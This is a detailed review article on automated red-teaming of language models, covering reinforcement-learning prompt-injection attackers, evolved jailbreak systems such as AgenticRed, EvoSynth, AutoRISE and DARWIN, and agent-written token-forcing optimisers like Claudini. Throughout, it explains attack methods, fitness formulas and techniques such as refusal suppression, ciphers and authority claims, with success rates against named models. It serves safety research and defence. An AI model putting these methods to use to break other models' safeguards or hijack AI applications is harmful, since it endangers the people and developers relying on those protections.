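Embedding distance is meant to compare texts by meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Substituting synonyms changes the distance little, but changing the topic changes it a lot, so one trick applied to ten different crimes can look like ten attacks. Damianakis and Psounis encountered this problem while surveying prompt injections. When they instructed an embedding model to represent how a text was built instead of what it asked for, the agreement between its clusters and their own classification was about halfway between chance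 and perfect.

These loopholes matter most when an attacker model trains on the measure. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, present RL-Hammer, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The attacker writes eight injections for each goal. Each earns 1 if the target carries out the planted instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and training then makes the better ones more likely according to

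advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attacks succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they provide no training signal, so RL-Hammer trains on a weak target alongside the robust one. On a test set of 100 injection tasks, its attack success rate was 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

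That formula doesn't encourage the attacker to look for a second trick once it has found one. Wen and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on fixed wording that it could wrap around any goal, at which point the attacker model was no longer needed. They tried four rewards for diversity, but the attacker raised its diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text, and often didn't find new strategies.

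### When more attacks make a worse training set

Developers retrain models on the attacks that red teaming finds, so repetitive attacks can affect the retrained model as well as the test report. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November 2026 experiment on this by researchers from KTH in Stockholm, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo. They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, which also trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026, *PISmith*) built PISmith to test defences against prompt injection.

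Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. The last row of the table gives each copy's result against the attack that worked best on it.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 385 (68.75%) | 187 (33.39%) |
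| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, out of 40 | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks but produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to both tools reusing a trick across tasks once it works. Both include checks meant to force variety, but those checks measure differences in wording.

The test used only 40 tasks. The eight-task gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points if the tasks are independent, so chance could account for much of it. The researchers also picked those tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so 47.5% is a rate for tasks known to be vulnerable, not an overall hijacking rate. Still, the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

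Repetition may not be the full explanation either. By the researchers' measure, both collections added little variety after the early part of training. That could explain why PISmith's extra attacks didn't help, but it is less clear why they would hurt. Perhaps thousands of near copies skewed the training towards the few tricks they shared.

Other evidence on narrow training sets is mixed. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that a narrower set worked almost as well as a broader one. After Qwen3-8B was trained on three attack strategies, three others succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% after training on all six. However, training without any attacks had already lowered the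 rate from 37.2% to 28.8%. Adding attacks lowered it only slightly further in either case, so this is a weak test of whether their variety matters.

The November study also introduced PIPETTE, a system that sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker model an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. PIPETTE then trains the target model to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. According to Zorz, off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against two small models trained this way. Attackers who could keep rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. After retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the target learns to respond to them, these results don't show how much the variety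 of attacks contributed.

### Counting techniques against a fixed list

Sorting attacks by technique requires a list of techniques. Until recently each team made its own, so nobody could compare the coverage of different tools. Damianakis and Psounis propose a shared list from their earlier survey. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and it sorts injections by how the text is built. The classes include faking the source of an instruction and giving the model a reason to comply. An attacker can change the topic and most of the wording and still be using the same technique. A tool's coverage is the share of the list for which it has at least one successful attack.

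Their own tool, AutoPI, works through the list. For each task, it first tries a standard injection. An attacker model then writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques and up to three new versions of each one that fails, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts per task.

Damianakis and Psounis also ran AutoPI in a second mode that ignores the list and keeps refining the standard injection. They tested both modes on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated everyday tasks for AI agents, with 529 attempts per task. Refining the standard injection broke 67.0% of the tasks using 20 of the 34 techniques, while working through the list broke only 42.9% but used 31. A tester who looked only at ASR would choose the refining mode and miss about a third of the techniques that work on this model.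 In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) also found trade-offs when they scored the range of risks that an attack system covers separately from the variety of its prompts.

Rival tools also found a narrower range of attacks. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of the tasks using as much compute as AutoPI's full sweep. Even in a longer run, its successful attacks used only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of those attacks involved a claim to some kind of authority.

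Testing AutoPI against the list it writes from is circular. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this by labelling every tool's attacks from the text alone and by comparing equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, Climbing the Hill 16.5, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, 20.4. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner is much smaller here than in the raw counts of 31 and 22. In embedding distance across all tasks, PIMiner equalled AutoPI under one embedding model and beat it under another.

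Rewording can also inflate coverage of a fixed list. The sub-techniques are recognisable surface forms, so one idea written in several of these forms counts several times. An injection that mixes five techniques gets credit for all five, even if only one had any effect. On a second, smaller benchmark where every tool had few successes, PIMiner covered more techniques than AutoPI, largely because each of its injections combined about five and AutoPI's fewer than two. A fixed list also omits techniques that nobody has thought of yet. Damianakis and Psounis call their list a heuristic approximation and plan to keep updating it.

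Coverage is also hard to measure on a model that rarely fails. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded on 6 of 97 tasks, the best competing methods on 5, and the standard injection alone on 4. The AutoPI paper's abstract reports this difference of one or two tasks as an ASR "between 20% and 50% higher".

Still, a developer has good reason to want coverage reported alongside ASR, because attackers will use whichever technique works best. Suppose a model withstands 90% of injections that claim authority, 85% of those that fake their source and 40% of those in disguised text. A test that leaves out disguised text would put the model's worst result at 85%. In general, if R(c) is the share of attacks of class c that the model withstands, then

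lowest R(c) among the classes tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all classes

and the test is accurate only if it happens to include the weakest class. A strong, adaptive attacker doesn't guarantee that. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of the scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to a single technique broke 64% of the same scenarios, so the general search had missed much of what that technique could do.

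ASR can also mislead a developer who is choosing between defences. Damianakis and Psounis describe a comparison of three prompt injection defences by how many distinct vulnerabilities each removed, where a vulnerability is a combination of attack method, setting and harmful result. PI-Guard lowered ASR the most but removed 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that still worked.

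## Evolving attack programs and whole red-teaming systems

Most of the searches described so far change the wording of prompts but not the human-written code that runs the search. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) is a recent example. It starts with more than 128,000 adversarial prompts and scores each reply from 0 to 100. After a low score it moves to a different part of the collection, after a middling score it tries similar prompts, and after a high score it applies a stronger transformation. Pai and colleagues acknowledge that such a search can cover only what its starting prompts and list of transformations allow.

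Other teams let language models rewrite the code as well. Unlike a prompt, a program can call an attacker model, read the target's replies, choose a technique to suit the request, and stop when further attempts look pointless. Suppose a target refuses role-play prompts about weapons but complies with role-play prompts about fraud. A prompt search would keep rewording the weapons prompts, but a model with access to the code could add a rule that uses a different technique for each kind of request.

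### How AgenticRed designs a system

AgenticRed adapts Meta Agent Search, which Jeff Clune, who co-invented MAP-Elites, developed with two colleagues for tasks such as mathematics and coding. A language model called the meta agent reads an archive of existing systems and their scores, then writes the code for a new one. The search tests the new system, adds it to the archive with its score, and repeats.

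Yuan and colleagues first tried this method unchanged, and it barely worked. The best of eight general-purpose starting systems had an ASR of 6% against Llama-2-7B, and the three systems the meta agent designed got 2%, 2% and 0%. None of them could query the target or the judge, so they had no feedback. The meta agent in that trial was GPT-3.5, a weak model by then, which probably also hurt the results.

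The full version uses GPT-5 as the meta agent and gives it two ready-made functions. One sends a prompt to the target, with the temperature set to 0 so that the same prompt should always get the same reply. The other returns the judge's verdict and the associated probability.

The starting archive contains two systems. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own output. The stronger system is a variant of Adversarial Reasoning, in which the attacker model writes prompts by following a passage of reasoning that the search gradually improves. The original method scores a prompt by how likely the target is to begin its reply with a given phrase, much as AutoDAN does, so it needs the target's word probabilities. Yuan and colleagues used the judge's probabilities instead, which lets the variant attack a black-box target. Their judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether an attack succeeded,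 and a prompt scores better the less likely the judge is to answer "no".

In each generation, GPT-5 writes three candidate systems. Its instructions describe what the judge counts as a success, name Adversarial Reasoning as the method to beat, and ask for something new rather than a copy. Each candidate then runs on 16 goals from HarmBench. If the code crashes, GPT-5 sees the error message and tries to fix it. The candidate with the highest success rate goes through:

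A(n+1) = the A in C(n) with the highest ASR(A, T, J, d)

Here C(n) is the set of three candidates, T is the target, J is the judge and d is the sample of 16 goals. If the candidates succeed on 9, 12 and 11 goals, AgenticRed keeps the one that succeeded on 12 and discards the other two, along with any good ideas in them. It then runs the selected candidate on 50 goals and adds it to the archive with that result. A full search lasts ten generations.

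A test with only sixteen goals is noisy. Each goal is worth more than six percentage points, and a system with a true success rate of 80% will often score between 70% and 90%. The larger evaluation gives a better estimate of the winner's true success rate, but a better candidate may already have been eliminated because it scored low by chance on the first test.

The search is evolutionary only in a loose sense. Selection compares programs only within a generation, so a winner joins the archive even if it is worse than earlier ones. There is also no fixed rule for combining two programs, and GPT-5 instead reads the archive and chooses what to build on.

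AgenticRed also passes on a memory of failed and successful prompts. Before launching an attack, a system checks whether the same prompt has already failed. The successful prompts are used in a separate mode that rewards variety, where a candidate's fitness is the average novelty of its successful prompts. A prompt's novelty is its average embedding distance from the most similar earlier successes.

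The selection formula does not reward using fewer queries, and GPT-5's instructions include a note that more iterations tend to raise the success rate. Some of the improvement over the generations could therefore come from longer searches instead of better ideas. However, Yuan and colleagues found that after the success rate levelled off, later systems needed fewer queries per success.

### Open-weight results on two scales

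Yuan and colleagues ran separate searches against three small open-weight models. Mixtral-8x7B was the attacker model for the two Llama targets, and Qwen3-8B was both attacker and target in the third search.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, HarmBench ASR | 4% | 14% | 58% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, HarmBench ASR | 36% | 62% | 83% |
| Adversarial Reasoning, HarmBench ASR | 60% | 88% | 80% |
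| AgenticRed, HarmBench ASR | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| AgenticRed, StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The Llama 2 result is the most impressive, since PAIR and TAP had almost completely failed against that model. The search started from a version of Adversarial Reasoning that succeeded on 50% of goals, and raised the rate to 96% within six generations. On Qwen3-8B it needed only two generations, but even Self-Refine succeeded on more than half the goals there. The evolved systems also kept a 100% ASR on the request lists AdvBench and ClearHarm, and did well against several commercial models without retuning.

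A search that optimises one judge's verdict may end up exploiting that judge's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues therefore had people check a sample of the verdicts, with good agreement, and scored the responses again with the StrongREJECT rubric. The StrongREJECT scores look much lower than the ASRs, but they measure something else. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, use the same rubric and write it as

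score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s rates how specific the response is from 1 to 5, and c rates how convincing it is from 1 to 5. A response that complies and gets a 3 for specificity and a 4 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. The HarmBench judge would probably count it as a full success. If every response were like that one, the ASR would be 100% and the average StrongREJECT score 0.625.

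A score of 0.58 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the attacks worked. If the whole score comes from the 96% of responses counted as successes on Llama 2, those responses average about 3.4 out of 5 on each quality. But an average score of about 0.6 could also come from a mix of excellent answers and refusals, because the two judges may disagree about which responses are refusals.

The older attacks also rank differently under the rubric. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR has a higher ASR than AutoDAN-Turbo (75% against 62%) but a lower StrongREJECT score (0.12 against 0.23). If both figures come from the same runs, PAIR got more answers, but they had less substance. AgenticRed scores highest on both measures.

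Qi and colleagues report the same kind of gap for their own attack. It had an ASR of 99.7% and an average StrongREJECT score of 0.69 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 93.7% and 0.53 against GPT-5.5. The gap appears even though their main judge counts a response as a success only if it fulfils the harmful goal completely.

### What the search depends on

Yuan and colleagues changed one part of AgenticRed at a time, with Llama-2-7B as the target. When they switched to a weaker attacker model, Vicuna-13B, the evolved systems did worse but still beat Adversarial Reasoning and AutoDAN-Turbo. This fits earlier evidence from TAP that a good design can compensate for a weak attacker.

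Replacing the meta agent, GPT-5, with DeepSeek-R1 hurt the results more. The search improved only slightly on its starting archive and never produced a system as good as the best existing methods. DeepSeek-R1's systems also made much less use of starting instructions taken from published attacks. A ten-generation search takes five days and costs about $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for the processors that run the attacker, target and judge. The calls to GPT-5 cost about $10.

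The starting archive also affected the search. When Yuan and colleagues removed the variant of Adversarial Reasoning from it, the search stopped improving after the second generation, although GPT-5 still had all the functions it needed to build something similar. GPT-5 rediscovered the basic idea of proposing prompts and checking them, but its systems relied heavily on altering prompts at first, whereas those from the full archive used the judge's score to guide the search.

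There is less evidence that selection matters. The best success rate was 6 percentage points lower with one candidate per generation instead of three. That is a difference of three goals out of 50, and the single-candidate version also tried a third as many designs.

### New systems made from old ideas

The best system against Llama 2 contains its own evolutionary search. It starts with attack instructions from published research, keeps the ones that work best, joins the first half of one to the second half of another, and adds further requirements at random. It also collects phrases from the target's refusals and uses them to discourage similar refusals, a technique known as refusal suppression.

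Yuan and colleagues describe these strategies as emergent because nobody programmed them and they weren't in the archive. That fairly describes how the code came about, but the ideas were already in the research literature. AutoDAN, for example, was selecting and crossing prompts in 2023. GPT-5's training data presumably included descriptions of such methods, and its instructions encouraged it to draw on academic papers.

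The designs were also repetitive. All ten generations of the search against Llama 2 used attack templates and genetic operators (crossover and mutation), and eight used refusal suppression. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse, where the model keeps producing similar solutions, and warn that it prevents the discovery of novel attacks. Part of the repetition may be inherited, since GPT-5 read the earlier winners before writing each new system. When Yuan and colleagues compared the programs with an embedding model, neighbouring generations were the most similar, and programs evolved against Llama 2 formed a separate group from those evolved against Llama 3. However, the embedding model was made for sentences and short passages, so it is a crude way to compare programs hundreds of lines long.

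The variety-seeking mode produced successful prompts that were increasingly far apart in embedding space, but it does not solve this problem because a single design can generate very different prompts.

AgenticRed is good evidence that a strong language model can combine known techniques into a much better attack than the ones it starts with, for less than a week of an engineer's time costs, but it is weak evidence that such a model can invent a technique no researcher has described.

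### Three other things to evolve

AgenticRed searches for one system that works on any goal. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoSynth, which writes attack programs while it works on a particular goal. The tested version uses four agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A reconnaissance agent proposes a type of attack and a specific idea. A second agent writes a Python program that turns the goal into an opening prompt. It uses the judge's score and the target's reply to rewrite the code until the program runs properly and scores at least 3 out of 5. An exploitation agent then chooses a program and continues the conversation for up to five turns. If the attack fails, a coordinator works out whether the idea or the code was at fault and sends the job back to the responsible agent.

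EvoSynth keeps its programs and can use them again on later goals. Each program has a running score Q for a given type of attack, which changes after every use:

new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × reward

The chance of choosing a program is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the program's score and a larger β makes the choice more random. With the default β of 0.5, a program with a score of 5 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 4.

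*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a simpler system, AutoRISE. It gives a coding agent a single file that contains the whole attack strategy, from the prompt templates to the rules for choosing targets. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads detailed results from the last test, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong, edits the file, and runs a new five-minute test. It keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the old version. It also records what it has learned. The loop comes from AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's project for automating machine learning experiments. AutoResearch also inspired Claudini, which writes new optimisation algorithms for attacks.

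The score for each test is

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

with every part between 0 and 1. Diversity measures how much the prompts in one test differ from each other, and novelty is the share that differ enough from those of the last three tests. A category of harm counts as covered after three successes, and a target after one. Suppose an edit raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers novelty from 0.9 to 0.5. The first change adds 0.03 to the score and the second subtracts 0.04, so the agent undoes the edit. AgenticRed's ordinary fitness measure would have favoured it.

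DARWIN evolves text strategies rather than code. Each strategy is a reusable template for disguising a request, and the pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200 in Qi and colleagues' experiments. New strategies come from public sources such as technical documents and online discussions, from crossing and mutating existing strategies, and from analysing failed attacks. DARWIN rejects new strategies that are too similar to existing ones, tests the rest on a safety-trained model in a sandbox, and adds those with a high enough success rate to the pool.

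During an attack, DARWIN can apply up to three strategies on top of each other, which gives about 200³, or eight million, possible sequences. It learns which strategy to try after another has failed. T(i, j) is its preference for strategy j after strategy i, and each attempt updates it:

new T(i, j) = T(i, j) + α × [reward + γ × (best T from j) − T(i, j)]

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.5, a current preference of 0.2, and a best follow-up preference of 0.4, a success with a reward of 1 raises the preference to 0.3. A failure with a reward of 0 leaves it at 0.2, because strategy j still leads to a promising next step. EvoSynth's update has the same form but omits the next-step term, because most of its attacks succeed after a few attempts.

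| System | What it evolves | Fitness signal | Judge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | Code for a complete red-teaming system | ASR on 16 goals, then on 50 for the winner | HarmBench classifier | Ten generations of three candidates; each system sets its own number of queries |
| EvoSynth | Attack programs written for individual goals | Judge's score from 1 to 5, plus the target's reply | Majority of three models; only a 5 counts | 180 target queries per goal |
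| AutoRISE | One file of strategy code | Weighted score, 60% of it success rate | Majority of three models | 36 or 150 tests of five minutes each |
| DARWIN | A pool of text strategies | ASR in a sandbox for admission; rewards from the judge during attacks | GPT-4o; only a 5 counts | 60 target queries per goal |

### How much the code matters

Gautam and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether rewriting code helps. They started three agents from the same file, which contained nine known attack techniques, and gave each agent 30 tests against GPT-4.1. One agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. A second could also add new techniques as text templates. The third could change anything in the file.

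| What the agent could change | Average success rate, last 13 tests | Best success rate in one test |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers and text templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the file | 79% | 85% |

The agent with full access did best on average, but its best test was only two points better than the template agent's. The main difference was consistency. New templates helped the template agent for one or two tests, after which its prompts became too similar to earlier ones. The agent with full access wrote eight functions that build prompts by combining techniques, along with rules that match techniques to categories of harm, which gave it a steadier supply of new prompts. The comparison used only one target, and Gautam and colleagues don't know whether the advantage would grow or shrink against a stronger one.

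Chen and colleagues replaced EvoSynth's agents one at a time with simpler alternatives. Replacing the agent that writes programs lowered the average ASR from 95.9% to 68.1%, by far the largest drop, so EvoSynth evidently depends on its programs. But other attacks can do well without programs. X-Teaming, which plans its attacks in ordinary language, reached 85.7% in the same study.

Chen and colleagues also argue that complex code defeats the strongest models. Across 775 programs, they found that success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose with the density of the code's structure (correlation 0.13) and with the number of calls to other language models (0.20). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success.

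DARWIN's results are another reason for doubt, since it reached an ASR of 93.7% against GPT-5.5 using only text strategies. Its fixed code already does some of what the AutoRISE agent had to add, such as combining techniques and choosing them to suit the target. Evolving the code may matter less when people have already written a flexible program. Nobody has tested this directly, because Qi and colleagues didn't compare DARWIN with a system that writes code.

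### Where the attack ideas come from

Chen and colleagues present EvoSynth as working without existing attack plans, but the instructions for its reconnaissance agent list five families of attack, including role play and disguised text, though the agent may add others. Their showcase program combines familiar techniques in a way that may be new. It takes a random path through a set of story elements and then disguises the request with several encodings.

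EvoSynth's prompts were more varied than X-Teaming's, with a median embedding distance of 0.82 compared with 0.63. Chen and colleagues take this as strong evidence of invention, but a single program that picks encodings at random could produce much of that variety.

In AutoRISE, the agent relied mainly on new techniques when the ones it started with rarely worked. Gautam and colleagues ran it once against four moderately robust models and once against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to attack. In the first run, 90% of the successes came from three of the original nine techniques. In the second, the original techniques worked only 1–2% of the time, and the agent added two others that accounted for 97% of the successes. One hides requests in a cipher, and the other fills the prompt with harmless examples. Researchers had published attacks of both kinds in 2024, and the agent's instructions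 included a list of techniques and hints about attacking frontier models.

DARWIN borrows attack strategies from published work. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, its ASR fell from 78.2% to 52.0% when Qi and colleagues removed these outside strategies, and to 56.5% when they removed crossover and mutation. An attacker that picked at random from 200 strategies found by outside search reached only 25.2%. The published strategies were therefore useful, but they worked much better after DARWIN had filtered them, altered them and learned how to combine them.

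A model that resists every published technique when testers try them one at a time may still fail against a combination, and these systems make it cheap to search for combinations. AutoRISE's two runs together took about 15 hours and cost $116 in model calls.

### Why the success rates aren't a ranking

EvoSynth's average ASR was 95.9% on HarmBench goals across seven models, while AutoRISE's was 40.0% across five models that it hadn't attacked during development. These averages aren't directly comparable. EvoSynth adapts to each target and may query it up to 180 times per goal. For AutoRISE, Gautam and colleagues selected 200 prompts that had succeeded during the search and sent them unchanged to every model, so its ASR is the share of those fixed prompts that worked. On GPT-4o, which both teams tested, the ASR was 97.5% for EvoSynth and 58% for AutoRISE.

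The same problem affects the comparison methods. Chen and colleagues reported an ASR of 75.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo against GPT-4o. Gautam and colleagues, who again sent the prompts unchanged, reported 31% for a version of it against the same model.

Comparisons within one study are safer, but an average can hide large differences between target models. EvoSynth's average lead over X-Teaming is about ten points. On DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, the lead is 1.5 points or less because X-Teaming already succeeded at least 96% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is 33 points (85.5% against 52.5%). Chen and colleagues also found that half of EvoSynth's programs were used on at least 45% of the goals, so many of them were less specific to one goal than one would expect from the method.

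AutoRISE's headline result is a gain of 17 points over the strongest existing collection of attack prompts, JBDistill-Bench, on the five models held out from development:

| Held-out model | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% |

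Most of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which AutoRISE had attacked during development. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, and the gain is half as large. The prompts from the run against the harder models transferred more evenly, working 40% to 45% of the time on Phi-4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, but 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2.

Individual successes were also difficult to repeat on the models that were harder to attack. When Gautam and colleagues sent the prompts again, only about 29% of the successes against GPT-5.4 and 43% of those against o4-mini recurred, because the models choose their words partly at random. The overall success rates barely changed between runs.

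Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN and six other attacks on four commercial and open-weight models, limiting each attack to 60 queries per goal. DARWIN had the highest ASR on every model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 it reached 78.2%, compared with 36.2% for the next best attack. But DARWIN carries its learned preferences from one goal to the next, so by the end of the benchmark it is using results from hundreds of earlier goals as well as the 60 queries allowed for the current one. The other attacks were allowed to do this too, but some don't learn anything they could carry over.

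Qi and colleagues also used DARWIN to train a guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the target. They trained it repeatedly on new attacks while the attacker evolved in response. The guardrail caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for one trained on a fixed set of the final attacker's prompts. The success rate of attack families absent from its training data fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end.

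## Coding agents that write new optimisation algorithms

AutoRISE's coding agent writes programs that compose readable prompts and use only the target's replies. Agents can also write white-box attacks on open-weight models. These add little to jailbreaking, since an attacker with the parameters could retrain the model instead, but they matter for prompt injection, where someone else runs the model. If a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model, develop an injection on that copy, and email it to the assistant.

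### Forcing a model to produce chosen tokens

Most white-box attacks add a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the prompt. They search for the suffix that makes the model most likely to produce a chosen target sequence, and measure progress by the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | c(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to T

In this formula, x is the suffix, c(x) is the full input containing it, t₁ to t_T are the target tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to the next token. Suppose the target has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.36, so the loss is −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02, or 0.34 per token. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. AutoDAN's fitness score is the negative of this loss.

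Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a target sequence that only begins to agree to the request, and relies on the model to continue from there. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* gives two reasons for not using a complete harmful answer as the target. Many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and a suffix that forces one particular text is no use for other requests.

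The search is difficult because tokens are discrete, so the suffix can't be adjusted gradually. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change a single token, and testing each one exactly requires running the model. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate roughly how every possible replacement would change the loss. It then shortlists the most promising replacements for each position, calculates the exact loss for a random sample of them, makes the best replacement, and repeats.

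Small changes to such an algorithm can greatly affect its success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works almost the same way as GCG but picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. Researchers have since published dozens of variations on GCG.

### The Claudini loop

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to improve these algorithms using autoresearch, Karpathy's edit-and-test loop, which AutoRISE also follows. Karpathy says the loop can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The token-forcing loss is a good fit because a computer can calculate it exactly without a judge.

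The main version uses Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The agent writes algorithms that search for attack strings, rather than writing the strings itself. It starts with the code of 33 published attacks and the loss each one achieved. In each round, it reads the existing methods and results, writes a new optimiser, and runs it on a set of training targets. Every optimiser gets the same suffix length and the same amount of computation, so a new one can't score better just by running for longer. The researchers score the results on targets that the agent never sees.

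In the main experiment, the optimiser had to make a model output a target of ten random tokens, using a prompt that contained only a 15-token suffix. Random targets have no meaning, so an optimiser can't succeed by exploiting how models react to particular phrases. The agent ran 100 experiments with five training targets. The researchers moved it from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B as progress on each model levelled off.

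For comparison, the researchers tuned each of the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a Bayesian optimisation program that uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen. The best result was a loss of 1.41 per token, which the agent beat by its sixth experiment. The agent's 82nd version reached 0.12. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 24% and 89% for each target token.

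The improvement was much less consistent on other models. The next table gives losses on held-out targets for GCG, I-GCG (a descendant of GCG with the lowest average among the tuned methods), and the agent's version 82. The agent never worked on the last two models.

| Model | GCG | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
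| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On average, version 82's loss was about a quarter lower than that of tuned I-GCG. On Llama-2-7B, version 82 did worse than plain GCG from 2023, although the agent ran 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the published method ADC reached a loss of 0.27 with its default settings, better than any of the agent's versions. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because Optuna tuned the published methods on Qwen alone.

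### From random tokens to prompt injection

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data it processes. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues tested the optimisers from the random-token experiment on it, using 50 held-out instructions. In each case, the injection told the model to print a fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-written optimisers succeeded on all 50, and the best tuned published method succeeded on 41 (82%). The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. In a separate search against an open-weight model that OpenAI released to screen other models' messages, the best agent-written optimiser succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published method.

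The optimisers carried over to a new task, but the 100% success rate overstates the danger to a working application. Printing one word is a modest goal compared with getting an assistant to send money or files. The researchers also fed tokens directly to the model. Some of the suffixes would split into different tokens if they were written out as text, so an attacker who can only plant text in an email or web page might not be able to use them.

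### Where the improvements came from

Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. Opus, for example, combined ADC with a gradient-rescaling method developed for GCG. ADC lets each position in the suffix hold a weighted mixture of tokens, which an optimiser can adjust smoothly, and gradually narrows each mixture to one token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model running in a separate loop, also combined these methods and reached about the same loss. Version 82 was one of 46 variants of a single design that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stuck search, such as replacing some tokens at random.

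Recombining existing methods can still be a real advance. GCG was a careful combination of elements that already existed in similar forms. But recombination depends on having good methods to combine. Opus's best training loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only GCG and internet access, which is worse than Optuna achieved by tuning published methods. GPT-5.5's best loss was 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with GCG alone.

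Coding agents don't always beat conventional tuning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Karpathy's original task of improving the training of a small language model. Opus 4.6, free to edit the code, reached an average score of 0.9770, where lower is better. A standard Bayesian method that could change only 14 settings reached 0.9768, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. A hybrid in which a conventional optimiser made most of the proposals and Opus made the rest did best, at 0.9739. The agent probably had a bigger advantage in Claudini because the best designs needed parts from several methods, and Optuna could tune only one method at a time.

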